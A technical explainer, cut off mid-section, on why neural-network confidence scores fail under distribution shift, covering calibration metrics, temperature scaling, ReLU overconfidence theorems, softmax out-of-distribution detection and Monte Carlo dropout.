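# Why uncertainty estimates fail under distribution shift, and what Monte Carlo dropout costs as a remedy

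## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

A neural network classifier normally reports its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the class it chooses. Engineers tune or check confidence on data similar to the training data, then rely on it in use, where the data may differ. This difference is called distribution shift. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have studied how reliable confidence is after a shift, and whether Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, gives a more reliable estimate.

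In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, drew a red box round one object in each, and had small vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) pick the object's name from four options. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on clear photographs. Its accuracy fell to 74% when visibility was 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres, and 25% at 3.9 metres, the rate expected from guessing. Yet its average confidence was still 0.81 in the thickest fog, where visibility was 1.95 metres.

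A user can reasonably trust an answer this model gives with 95% confidence on clear pictures, but not on murky ones. When visibility was 15.6 metres or less, in fog or in a simulated underwater version, only 45% of the 4,112 answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right. The fog is synthetic, and the visibility figures depend on an estimated depth for each photograph. Not all five models in the study behaved this way. SmolVLM2's confidence fell as its accuracy fell, though it was underconfident in light fog, where its confidence averaged 0.70 and 86% of its answers were right.

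### From logits to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can be any size and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

where z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Take a network that knows three classes, car, bus and lorry, and gives them logits of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Only the differences between logits matter here: −7, −9 and −10 would give exactly the same probabilities.

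Several scores can reduce such a list to one number. The top probability is the largest entry, 0.844. The margin is the gap between the two largest, 0.844 − 0.114 = 0.730. Entropy, which uses the whole list, is the sum of −p ln p over the classes, here 0.143 + 0.248 + 0.133 = 0.524. It ranges from 0 (all the probability on one class) to ln 3 = 1.099 (an even split). High entropy indicates doubt, whereas a high margin or top probability indicates confidence. *UncertaintyZoo* (2025), a software toolkit for uncertainty estimates, includes all of these scores.

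Top probability, margin and entropy can disagree about which prediction is more uncertain. The lists (0.50, 0.50, 0) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top probability, but the first is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.25) and the second is more uncertain by entropy (1.04 against 0.69). All three count as heuristic uncertainty estimates because none is guaranteed to track error.

### Calibration, worked by hand

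A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, the probability that a prediction made with confidence p is correct must equal p.

No finite test set can check this directly, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets round the problem by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averaging the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

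ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total number of predictions. Ten invented predictions, grouped into bins 0.2 wide, illustrate the calculation.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.95 wrong, 0.92 right, 0.90 right, 0.85 wrong | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
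| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 right, 0.70 wrong, 0.65 right | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 right, 0.45 wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.17, or 17%, and nearly all of it comes from the confident answers. Guo and colleagues found ECEs typically between 4% and 10% in the networks they tested on unshifted data, and 16.5% for one 110-layer network that sorted small colour images into 100 classes.

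ECE measures the size of the calibration error but not its direction. To show the direction, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) also computes mean confidence minus mean accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident. In the example, this difference is 0.77 − 0.60 = 0.17, which equals the ECE because no bin is underconfident.

The ECE also has the weakness that it depends on the choice of bins. Sorting the same ten predictions into bins 0.1 wide raises it from 0.17 to 0.31. Ten predictions are far too few, but the dependence on binning does not vanish with more data. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) criticize the measure for a different reason: it counts a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. At a confidence of 0.55, such a gap means 50% errors where the user expected 45%, but at 0.95 it means 10% where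 the user expected 5%, twice as many.

Two other measures do not use bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true class. In the vehicle example it is 0.17 if the vehicle is a car and 3.17 if it is a lorry. The penalty has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the same example it is (0.844 − 1)² + 0.114² + 0.042² = 0.04 if the vehicle is a car and 1.64 if it is a lorry.

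Papers define the Brier score in different ways. Lehmann and colleagues add up the squared errors, so scores run from 0 to 2, while Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, also divide by the number of classes. A third version uses only the chosen answer and squares the difference between its confidence and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong.

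NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by giving the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. In the table above, 6 of the 10 answers were right. Replacing every confidence with 0.60 puts all ten predictions in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the ECE is 0. The predictions are then perfectly calibrated, but their confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The same holds for a model that ignores its input and always gives each class its overall frequency, or base rate. Choosing the right constant also requires knowing the accuracy beforehand. A model's calibration can change when the data do, so if fog lowers accuracy to 0.25, a constant confidence of 0.60 has an ECE of 0.35.

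### Ranking the errors

The constant cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this ability is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the win rate of a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. Ties count as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

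Of the ten predictions, 6 are right and 4 are wrong, which gives 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 14 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.58. The next table compares the original confidences with two alternatives for the same ten answers. The Brier score in the table is calculated only from the chosen answer.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
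|---|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a threshold at 0.985 would catch every mistake, but anyone who took the confidences at face value would expect almost no mistakes. The Brier score combines calibration and separation in one figure. Here the uninformative constant scores better than the original confidences because they are so overconfident and rank predictions so poorly.

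Real networks can also produce confidence scores that are badly misleading as probabilities of being right but work well for choosing which predictions a person should check. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and used its top softmax probability to detect its errors. The AUROC was 97%, even though the wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%.

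*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports the opposite case. It compares two confidence signals from one small model: the number the model wrote when asked how sure it was, and the average probability of the words in its answer. On clear photographs of food, both signals looked well calibrated because both were high and the model was 99% accurate. But the written number had an AUROC of 0.49, while the average probability had an AUROC of 0.92. This comparison is fragile because the model made only one mistake on about 100 pictures. However, the gap was similar on heavily downsampled pictures, where about eight answers were wrong and the AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.95.

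Distribution shift can damage the ranking of confidence scores as well as their calibration. In the fog experiment, the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-2B's confidence was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 0.89 at 15.6 metres and 0.53 at 1.95 metres. The last value is close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so no threshold would have helped at that visibility.

### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two situations that call for different tests. One is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. A bus photographed in light mist is still a bus, so accuracy, ECE and the Brier score still make sense. Ideally, confidence should fall as accuracy falls.

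In the other situation, the input belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning*, give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of a cactus. Softmax has to divide the whole probability between cat and dog, and might produce 0.15 and 0.85. Neither answer is correct, so accuracy and ECE do not apply. Researchers instead check whether confidence is lower, or entropy higher, than on familiar inputs. They can also use AUROC, which here measures how well a score separates familiar inputs from foreign ones. The term "out-of-distribution input" can refer to any input unlike the training data, but it often means one of these foreign inputs.

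Dense fog falls between the two. At 1.95 metres the models did no better than on a plain grey image. The object in the box is still a bus, but the picture no longer shows it, so a model can only guess among the four options and its confidence should be about 0.25.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains however many training examples are added, whereas epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. If a network misreads a bus in light mist because its training pictures were all sunny, the uncertainty is largely epistemic, and misty training pictures should help. If fog hides the bus completely, the uncertainty is aleatoric for any model that has only the photograph. Fakour and colleagues stress that the boundary between the two depends on which features the model receives, since an added radar reading, for example,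 might resolve the uncertainty about the hidden bus.

### Three procedures

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network by dividing every logit by the same positive number, the temperature τ, before the softmax. (Guo and colleagues call it T, but here T is the number of passes in MC dropout.) A τ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With τ = 2, the vehicle logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities go from 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 to 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Car is still the top class. Temperature scaling never changes the top class, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

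To find τ, an engineer sets aside labelled examples that the network did not train on, runs the network on them once, and picks the τ with the lowest NLL. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that exactly one τ is best as long as the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the fit pushes τ towards zero and the network's confidence in every answer towards 100%. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the later test data come from the same distribution.

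*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* gives temperature scaling as an example of an adjustment that doesn't change AUROC, since it only stretches or compresses the scale. This is true with two classes but can fail with three or more, because the new top probability also depends on how the rest is divided among the other classes. Martin-Maroto and colleagues make this caveat about renormalising across classes. For example, suppose one input has probabilities 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another has 0.51, 0.49 and practically 0. At τ = 2 their top probabilities become 0.48 and just over 0.50, so the second input now ranks above the first.

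A deep ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes a recipe that uses five networks by default. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently, with a proper scoring rule such as NLL as its loss. An optional step adds slightly perturbed training examples. At test time, every network receives the input, and the ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of their probabilities.

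MC dropout needs only one network. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derive it as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but the recipe itself is short:

1. Train the network with dropout. On each training pass, every unit in the chosen layers outputs zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate.
2. Leave dropout on at test time. Standard practice is to switch it off and scale the weights to compensate.
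3. Run the same input T times, with a fresh random choice of silenced units each time. Each run is a stochastic forward pass.
4. Average the T lists of probabilities. The largest entry of the average is the confidence.
5. Read off the spread, meaning how much the T outputs differ from one another.

In the original paper's derivation, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so the dropout rate is 1 − p.

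The spread of predictions across passes can distinguish inputs that have the same average. Suppose a two-class network gives the first class a probability of 0.5 on every pass for one input, but alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 for another. Both averages are 0.5, but the variance across passes is 0 for the first input and 0.16 for the second. Another common measure of the spread is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 for the first input and 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for the second. *UncertaintyZoo* treats the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

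Full MC dropout runs the whole network T times for each input. Last-layer dropout, a variant that Ovadia and colleagues also tested, applies dropout only to the final layer's inputs, so the earlier layers run once and only the final layer runs T times.

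## Mathematical results on softmax confidence away from the training data

### Calibration depends on the mix of inputs

Calibration is a property of a model on a particular data distribution. Guo and colleagues define it over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so a change in the input distribution alone can make a calibrated model miscalibrated.

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer, and is right on 95% of inputs from group A and 50% of inputs from group B. If 8/9 of the inputs come from A, its accuracy is 8/9 × 0.95 + 1/9 × 0.50 = 0.90, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the mix then shifts to half from each group, its accuracy falls to 72.5% and it is overconfident by 17.5 percentage points. This is a simple case of covariate shift, because the mix of inputs changes while the correct answer and the model's answer to each input stay the same.

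Temperature scaling does not help here. In a two-class task, confidence already equals accuracy on held-out examples with the original mix, so the best τ is 1 and fitting it changes nothing. On the new mix the best τ is 2.27, which lowers every confidence to 0.725, but finding that value requires labelled examples from the new mix. The same τ would make the model underconfident by 17.5 points on the original mix.

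If the mix shifted the other way, to cases from A alone, the model would be underconfident by 5 points. Reweighting therefore explains how calibration can fail after a shift, but not why the failure is so often overconfidence. Two sets of results address why confidence often doesn't fall when accuracy does. One concerns how training affects the logits, and the other the shape of the function a network computes.

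### How training inflates the logits

Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, which is the NLL computed on the training examples. Guo and colleagues pointed out that this loss can keep falling after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, because the network can still become more confident about them. With two classes, the loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the true class's logit minus the other logit. When m is 2, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits leaves the predicted class unchanged but cuts the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.0003.

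A misclassified example has the opposite effect. If its lead is −2, the same two doublings raise its loss from 2.13 to 4.02 and then to 8.00, so a few errors in the training set can limit the growth of the logits. When no errors remain, cross-entropy has no finite minimizer and gradient descent drives the size of the logits towards infinity, as *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) notes for data that a classifier can separate perfectly. Mattei and Loureiro's result about temperatures reflects the same effect, since the fitted τ goes to zero when a network classifies every held-out example correctly. Real training runs stop after a finite number of steps, with logits that are large but finite.

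This high confidence is correct on the training data, because a network that gets every training example right is calibrated on that data only if its confidence is 100%. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes how a well-separated training set forces the model to make very confident predictions, which leaves it overconfident on test data if it does worse there. This overconfidence can happen without any distribution shift.

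Experiments by Guo and colleagues in 2017 fit this account. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, ECE grew with the depth and width of the network. It fell with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept falling as weight decay increased well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. In one 110-layer network, the NLL on test data got worse late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the probability estimates worsened even as classification improved. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation. The miscalibration was easy to correct on data from the same distribution, where temperature scaling cut the ECE of another 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

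Later work showed that overconfidence also affects models simpler than large networks. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression without regularization is overconfident even when the examples far outnumber the input dimensions, and even when a logistic model generated the data.

Second, *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of why calibration differs between training and test data. It proves that the ECE is at most (K − 1) times the average of e^(−m), where K is the number of classes and m is the true class's smallest lead over the other classes under small changes to the input. For a right answer, confidence falls short of 1 by at most (K − 1)e^(−m). For a wrong answer, m is negative, so e^(−m) is greater than 1, while the gap between confidence and correctness is never more than 1.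 Training on cross-entropy raises the leads of the training examples and so drives the bound towards zero, but nothing raises the leads of misclassified test examples. An upper bound cannot prove that test ECE is high, but it was high in the paper's experiments with small networks. The clearest case was Muon, a recent optimizer, which produced unusually large leads on the training data and reduced training ECE to nearly zero while test ECE remained high.

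Third, some recent networks are underconfident on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested image classifiers on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, a recent network, was 86.2% accurate but underconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Distribution shift still tended to raise confidence relative to accuracy in every architecture, but in the recent networks this relative confidence started lower and rose less. Training on cross-entropy therefore commonly inflates logits, but heavy pretraining and newer forms of regularization can apparently offset this effect.

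### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the central theorem about distant inputs. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. By Theorem 3.1, for almost any input x to a classifier built from ReLUs, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a growing number α. This holds however the network was trained. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, and with max or average pooling.

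The proof has four steps.

1. For a given input, every ReLU is either on or off. As long as this pattern of on and off stays the same, each layer only multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, so the logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. There are finitely many patterns. They divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Every region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it.
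2. The points αx form a ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a convex region and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
3. In this last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. Let c be the class for which v_k · x is largest. Its lead over another class l is α(v_c − v_l) · x + (a_c − a_l). The second term is constant and the first grows in proportion to α.
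4. The probability of class c is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), summed over the other classes. Every lead tends to infinity, so the sum tends to 0 and the probability to 1.

Because step 3 requires one class to be strictly ahead, the theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region and excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie exactly. Hein and colleagues consider the assumption very weak, since identical rows would mean that two logits differ by the same constant throughout a region.

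A network with one input x and logits (x, −x) shows the effect. For positive x, its confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all the training examples lay between −1 and 1, its confidence would be higher at x = 5, where it has no data, than on any training example.

Temperature scaling cannot fix this. Dividing the logits by a fixed τ is the same as dividing the last layer's weights and biases by τ. The result is another ReLU network whose V has distinct rows wherever the original's did, so the theorem still applies. In the example, confidence becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−2x/τ)), so it reaches any given level at an input τ times as far out.

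| Temperature | Confidence at x = 1 | At x = 5 | At x = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 1.000 |
| τ = 2 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| τ = 25 | 0.520 | 0.599 | 0.982 |

A temperature of 25 lowers the confidence at x = 5 to 0.60, but it also leaves the confidence close to 0.5 at x = 1, where the network has training data, and by x = 50 the confidence is back at 0.98. Referring low-confidence answers to a person does not help either, because very distant inputs receive high confidence and so are not referred. These arguments concern the limit of very distant inputs. Measurements are needed to determine whether temperature scaling also fails under moderate shifts, and Hekler and colleagues found cases where it made calibration worse.

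Data errors rarely multiply every feature of an input by the same number. A more realistic error might affect a single laboratory value in a patient's record. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) shows that enlarging one feature drives confidence to 1 if, in the last region, that feature affects every logit, and each by a different amount. The paper also proves, under a similar condition, that entropy settles at a fixed value as the feature grows, as do the variance and mutual information computed from an ensemble or from MC dropout. So none of these scores keeps rising as the input moves further away, though the fixed value can be high. If half the passes end up certain of one class and half of another, the mutual information stays at ln 2, the maximum for two classes.

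### Networks that escape the theorem

The softmax is not the sole culprit. Radial basis function (RBF) networks can use the same softmax and behave in the opposite way. Each of their logits is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

f_k(x) = Σ w_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

where x_l is the l-th training example, w_kl is its weight for class k, and γ sets how quickly the bumps fade. Far from all the training examples every bump is close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and the softmax gives each class a probability of about 1/K.

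Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives the distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)]

With γ = 1, A = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is 4.65. Any input farther than 2.16 from every training example therefore gets a confidence between 0.09 and 0.11. The proof relies only on the difference between any two logits being at most A exp(−γr²).

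Hein and colleagues wrote that finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee is a very important open problem. A partial answer is to put a Gaussian distribution over the weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that this keeps confidence far from the data below a limit that is less than 1.

Theorem 3.1 also does not cover the many current networks that use layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input and so breaks the affine structure of step 1. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number by minimizing squared error. Without layer normalization, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets as the input moves away from the training data. With a single normalized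 layer anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for every training set. In the paper's small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, whereas the outputs of the normalized ones soon levelled off.

Bounded logits keep a classifier's confidence below 1, but even if two logits can differ by at most 10, two-class confidence can still reach 0.99995. The guarantee that outputs stay bounded also depends on how gradient descent selects the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that other weights can fit the training data equally well in a network with layer normalization and still give unbounded outputs.

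### Confidence measured on noise and unfamiliar images

Hein and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100. They then measured the networks' average confidence on images from other sources. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for using confidence to distinguish noise from the network's own test images.

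| Trained on | Confidence on own test images | On other datasets | On noise | AUROC for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 | 0.998 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 | 0.672 |

A network that spread its probability evenly over the classes would have a confidence of 0.1 on noise, or 0.01 if it was trained on CIFAR-100. All four networks were far more confident than that. Confidence still separated noise from real test images fairly well for every network except the CIFAR-100 one, and average confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones in every row.

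To test the theorem more directly, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by a growing factor until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so the multiplied inputs are generally not valid images, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to such a bounded range. However, when they forced the multiplied noise back into this range to make valid images, each network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

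Their remedy was to train the networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100 without raising the test error, but average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.764. Multiplying the noise could still produce 99.9% confidence, though the median factor required rose from 8 to 45. This fits the theorem, since training can move the region of extreme confidence further out but cannot remove it from a ReLU network.

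### The case for the softmax score

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, defend the softmax score as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. They do not dispute the theorem, but argue that the inputs it describes hardly matter in the usual applications. Images, text and sound have a limited range of values, so a photograph with its pixel values multiplied by 100 would not occur in practice. It is also unclear whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as unfamiliar. They use "far from the training data" to mean images from an unrelated dataset, with pixel values within the normal range.

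On that kind of test, the softmax score does much better than one might expect from the theorem. In the published results that Pearce and colleagues collected, its AUROC was between 75% and 99%, where chance is 50%, and methods designed for the task usually added only 1 to 5 points. MC dropout added even less in one comparison, raising the AUROC from 98.8% to 99.2% when the task was to tell MNIST digits from characters of other alphabets.

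Some results fall above or below these ranges. One specialized method raised the AUROC from 84.3% to 95.5% for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and tested against digits. Another raised it from 84.0% to 99.8% for a network whose training set included deliberately ambiguous digits. At the low end, the CIFAR-100 network of Hein and colleagues reached only 69% to 74% on other datasets. Small gains can also matter more than they appear to. In one of the collected comparisons, an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 raised the AUROC against house numbers from 93.0% to 97.7%, which cut the share of pairs in which the foreign image had the higher confidence by about two thirds, from 7.0% to 2.3%.

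Here too, softmax confidence can rank inputs fairly well even when it is misleading as a probability. The CIFAR-10 network in the table had an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, yet its AUROC for separating them from CIFAR-10 images was 0.85. Pearce and colleagues state that their results have no bearing on calibration. They also warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of out-of-distribution data, and they did not study covariate shift.

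### Why unfamiliar images often get lower confidence

Pearce and colleagues attribute the success of the softmax score to two implicit biases, tendencies that ordinary training produces without anyone designing them in. Both concern z, the vector of features that the network passes to its final layer. The logit of class k is the product of the length of z, the length of the class's weight vector w_k, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Confidence is therefore high when z is long and points in nearly the same direction as one of the weight vectors.

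The first bias is in how the weight vectors are arranged. In the trained networks that Pearce and colleagues examined, the vectors had similar lengths and were spread almost evenly, with a cosine of about −1/(K − 1) between any two, or an angle of about 120 degrees for three classes. The training examples of each class cluster around their own vector, leaving wide areas of low confidence between the clusters, where inputs unlike the training data can fall. Under simplifying assumptions about the clusters, Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimizes cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights.

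They also tested whether the arrangement of the final-layer weights matters. They froze these weights in various patterns, trained the rest of a small network on images of three digits, and used pictures of clothing as the out-of-distribution data. Accuracy was around 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or left trainable.

The second bias is that deep networks act as filters. Their later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes and discard most other information. A foreign image rarely has those features in the usual combinations, so its z tends to be shorter and to point in an unusual direction. A shorter z has the same effect as a higher temperature. If the weight vectors have length 1 and spread evenly, and z is equally distant in angle from all the classes except the nearest, confidence is

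1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))]

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and θ is its angle to the nearest weight vector. Take ten classes and a familiar image with a length of 10 and a cosine of 1. Its confidence is 0.9999. A cosine of 0.7 at the same length lowers this only to 0.997, and a length of 4 with a cosine of 1 gives 0.90. With both changes together, confidence falls to 0.74. The assumptions are strong, and Pearce and colleagues offer the formula as an aid to thinking about rankings.

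To test the filter more broadly, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then fed it 2^27 (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence were noisy but had recognizable features of the digits. In another experiment, adding layers continued to improve the AUROC after accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that depth strengthens the filter.

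This also explains why the example with logits (x, −x) is a poor guide to image classifiers. A single input number has no features to extract or filter, and making it larger is the only way to leave the training data. The same defence is less convincing for tables of measurements, the setting that concerned Ulmer and Cinà, because there may be few features and no fixed upper limit on their values.

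### Extrapolation or overlap

The softmax score can be wrong even on images unrelated to the training data, and Pearce and colleagues tried to measure why. In one main kind of failure, which the theorem describes, an unrelated image's features lie outside the training clusters but in a region where the softmax extrapolates with high confidence. In the other, which they call feature overlap, the network gives an unrelated image the same final-layer features as a training image. For example, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, mapped handwritten digits onto the features of ankle boots and classified them with high confidence.

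To separate the effects of extrapolation and overlap, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the final-layer features of the training data. This model can flag features outside the training clusters, even where the softmax is confident. They therefore counted its gain in AUROC over softmax entropy as the loss from extrapolation, and its remaining shortfall from 100% as the loss from overlap. They trained an 18-layer network on each of five datasets and used the other four as foreign data.

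| Trained on | AUROC of softmax entropy | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but its other figures require 10.7.)

On average, overlap reduced performance more than extrapolation did, which Pearce and colleagues believe goes against the common intuition in the field. However, extrapolation had the larger effect on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while overlap had the larger effect on the three sets of colour photographs. Much of the average difference comes from CIFAR-100. Without it, the mean reductions are 4.7 points for extrapolation and 4.9 for overlap.

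The division also depends on the density model. If the mixture of Gaussians describes the features badly, despite the considerable effort put into tuning it, its errors count as overlap. The figure for extrapolation includes cases where the training classes are hard to tell apart. Familiar images then rightly get low confidence, which makes unfamiliar ones harder to pick out. The experiment is good evidence that overlap is a serious problem for photographs, but weaker evidence for an exact ranking of the two causes.

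Pretraining almost removed both problems in a further test. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on one of five image sets (satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves), again using the other four as foreign data. The mean AUROC was 99.5% with softmax entropy and 100.0% with the density model. These subjects look very different, so the test was probably easier than telling apart two sets of everyday photographs.

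Overlap in the final-layer features z limits any method that uses only those features. If a digit and an ankle boot produce the same z, such a method cannot tell them apart. Last-layer dropout, for example, gives both images the same distribution of outputs, however many passes it uses. Full MC dropout also varies the earlier layers from pass to pass, so it might distinguish the two images.

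## Mathematical results on what Monte Carlo dropout measures

Gal and Ghahramani justified treating the spread across MC dropout passes as epistemic uncertainty by showing that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference. Later papers worked out what the spread depends on in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. In the simplest of these networks, the spread depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer usually picks in advance, but not on the amount of training data.

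Below, p is the dropout rate, K is the number of units in a layer, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. (Gal and Ghahramani use the precision, 1/σ², and write it τ, but τ is the temperature here.)

### Random masks as a distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The distribution before training is the prior. The training data turn it into the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The network's prediction is the average output of all possible networks, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. The probable networks agree on inputs where the data determine the answer but can disagree on others, and this disagreement is the epistemic uncertainty.

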